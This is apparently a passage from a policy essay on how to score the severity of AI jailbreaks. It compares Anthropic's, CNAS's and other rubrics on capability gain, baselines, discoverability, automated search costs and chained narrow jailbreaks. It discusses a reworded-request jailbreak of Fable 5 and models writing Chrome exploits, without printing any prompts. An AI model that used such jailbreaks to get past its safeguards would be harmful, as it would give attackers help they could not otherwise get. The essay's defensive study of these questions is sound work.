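|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Depends on what weaker models can do | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | Several flaws and one exploit demonstration, all in code review | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | People turned the output into test scripts in several manual steps | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | A reworded request, apparently found with little searching | 2 | 2 |

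The two columns differ only in the score for capability gain. With a gain of 3, the jailbreak totals 7 of a possible 12 points, and the floor should keep its severity grade well above the lowest. With a gain of zero, it totals 4 points, and the ceiling would keep its grade low even if it scored 3 on every other component.

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that unlocked abilities only Mythos 5 has would probably score 4 for capability gain, because Anthropic says that model outperforms all but the most skilled human experts. Its scores on the other axes would also count towards its severity level. Even if those scores were low, a grader could raise the level because a single answer was dangerous enough.

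In an intermediate case, weaker models might find the same flaws but need many more attempts. According to Mitchell, a technique can count as severe on Anthropic's scale if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires. Saving an attacker twenty runs might therefore justify a score of 1, especially if an expert would have had to check each run by hand. Anthropic's statement that other models "could identify" the flaws doesn't establish whether the right score is 0 or 1, and a jailbreak needs at least 1 on this axis for the other axes to count.

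Sacks and Moussouris could have filled in the other three rows almost identically. A shared scale wouldn't have ended their June dispute, but it would have made clear to everyone that they needed to compare Fable with weaker models on harder flaws. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run such comparisons routinely. The two organizations would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry.

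### Who sets the baseline

Capability gain is measured relative to other tools, so whoever chooses those tools has a lot of control over the score. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from harmonising their practices. The two scales do not fully settle which baseline to use.

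Anthropic compares a jailbreak with tools and information that attackers already have, such as scanners, public exploit collections and similar public resources. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum also counts black-market services. The two baselines could give different results when a jailbreak offers the same help as a tool that criminals sell only to people they trust. The jailbreak adds nothing for a well-connected gang that can buy the tool, but a good deal for a teenager who can't.

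A grader could score the jailbreak separately for a novice and for a skilled group, then use the higher score. The grader should publish the level with the tools tested, the number of attempts for each and the date, so that an outsider could repeat the comparison or redo it when a new model comes out.

### Developers as graders

A developer that gives a jailbreak a low severity level has less reason to withdraw a profitable model. The blog Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as a vulnerability score run by software vendors. It would prefer that an industry body take over the work, such as OWASP, a security nonprofit that is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The blog's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias.

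Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, yet agrees with the company that Amazon's jailbreak was minor at most. Techzine admits knowing very little about the details and relies on Anthropic's tests of other models, so its agreement adds little independent support. Moussouris's opinion is more independent, because she read the report and said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an account quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), though her post doesn't include any tests of her own.

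Leaving developers out would be impractical, because only Anthropic has the logs and can easily compare a jailbroken Fable 5 with the same model without safeguards. Governments aren't neutral either, since an agency that has already ordered a shutdown has a reason to find the jailbreak serious. A sensible division would have the developer propose the four scores and hand over the evidence, while an outside body reruns the capability-gain tests, because that score matters most and is the easiest to bias by choosing convenient flaws for the tests.

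Even honest graders can differ a lot. When Claude and software maintainers rated the same ordinary software flaws, Claude put more than nine in ten in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put only about half there. Before adopting either scale, its sponsors could have several teams grade the same twenty jailbreaks, then publish how often the teams agree.

### Automated search and the discoverability score

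Discoverability is meant to measure how soon other attackers will have the technique. Automated search makes this harder to judge, because a program may find in a day a jailbreak that would take a person months.

The cost also depends on the target. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 for about $58 each but found none for Fable 5. A grader could therefore express discoverability as an estimated search cost for a particular model and date. The estimate would have to be based on the best search attackers are likely to have, which may be better than FAR.AI's.

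A high search cost offers less protection when many attackers are searching. In the earlier calculation, an attacker with $1,000 had about a 7% chance of finding a jailbreak that costs $14,200 on average. If ten such attackers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−10,000/14,200), or about 51%. If that attacker then publishes the prompt, the score goes from the bottom of the scale to the top within hours.

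Anthropic's rubric also combines how easy a technique is to find and who already knows about it into one score. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but it gets 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Amazon's finding seems to meet both conditions, because the researchers apparently found it with little effort and reported it privately. Keeping it confidential wouldn't have stopped anyone else from thinking of the same rewording. The rubric would be better if it scored how easily a stranger could find the technique independently and recorded separately who knows about it now.

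CNAS's proposal does part of this with a "diffusion" axis that runs from one sophisticated team, through less capable groups that share methods, to open publication. Publishing a technique ranks as less serious than publishing a finished prompt.

Developers have some control over how fast a technique spreads. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. A researcher whose report gets no answer may eventually publish the jailbreak, which makes it more severe on either scale.

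### Low levels that add up

Suppose an attacker needs help with five steps of an operation and has a different narrow jailbreak for each. A grader who assesses each jailbreak separately may rate all five as low severity, since each unlocks only one task. But together they cover the whole operation, much as one universal jailbreak would.

Anthropic partly addresses this, because one of its reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level is that it can be combined with other unfixed jailbreaks. But the grader has to know about the others. If two of the five work on Claude and three on Gemini, neither developer may know about all five unless the companies share their reports.

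Scoring each step separately can also miss a capability gain. If other tools can do each of the five steps, each jailbreak scores zero for capability gain. But an agent that does all five in a row without a person may still let an attacker hit ten companies in the time he used to need for one. Graders should therefore measure capability gain on whole operations as well as single tasks. CNAS has a "depth" axis, which separates a jailbreak that works for one message from one that lasts through a conversation or a long agent task. The other two scales have no separate score for this, although a grader could account for some of it under breadth or ease of use.

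The number of unfixed jailbreaks matters as well as their severity. Anthropic says only that each level is several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 (critical) jailbreak is 5³ = 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. A developer with 125 unfixed CJS-1 jailbreaks would then carry about as much risk as one with a single CJS-4, provided the harms are separate and can be added together. If most of the 125 are variations on one idea, the total risk is much lower and one fix may remove them all. A developer could check for this overlap by reporting its unfixed jailbreaks grouped by underlying weakness.

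### How a weak rival lowers the score

Under both scales, a jailbreak's capability gain is smaller if attackers can get the same help from another model. One such model may be the recent GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic had it write exploits for Google's Chrome browser in a sandbox. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56 of 410. If the runs are independent, a difference that small could easily be luck. Two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded.

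Anthropic published these results as a warning about GLM-5.3, but they also weaken the case for treating a jailbreak of Anthropic's own models as severe. An attacker who can run GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed would gain little on this kind of task by jailbreaking Fable 5. But running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power, so a jailbreak of a hosted model could still help someone without the hardware.

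Lowering a jailbreak's score is reasonable when the alternative is a model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall it. It is much less reasonable when the alternative is another company's hosted model. Suppose an attacker succeeds 20% of the time with ordinary tools and 32% of the time with a jailbroken version of either model A or model B. A grader who counts jailbroken B among the available tools gives A's jailbreak a capability gain of zero. If B's grader also counts jailbroken A, both jailbreaks end up at the bottom of the scale, even though fixing both would cut the attacker's success rate by 12 points.

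Each grader is right that fixing one model alone achieves nothing, but it is a mistake to conclude that neither jailbreak needs fixing. 0DIN, an organisation that pays bounties for jailbreaks, takes nearly the opposite approach in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Its score runs from 0 to 10 and rises when a jailbreak works on more companies' models.

A grader could avoid the trap by scoring capability gain against two baselines. The first would include everything an attacker can use today, so a developer could see how much its own fix would achieve. The second would leave out hosted models that their developers could still repair, so a government could see how much it could achieve by getting all those developers to act. Both baselines would include GLM-5.3. In the example, A's jailbreak adds nothing against the first baseline and 12 points against the second.
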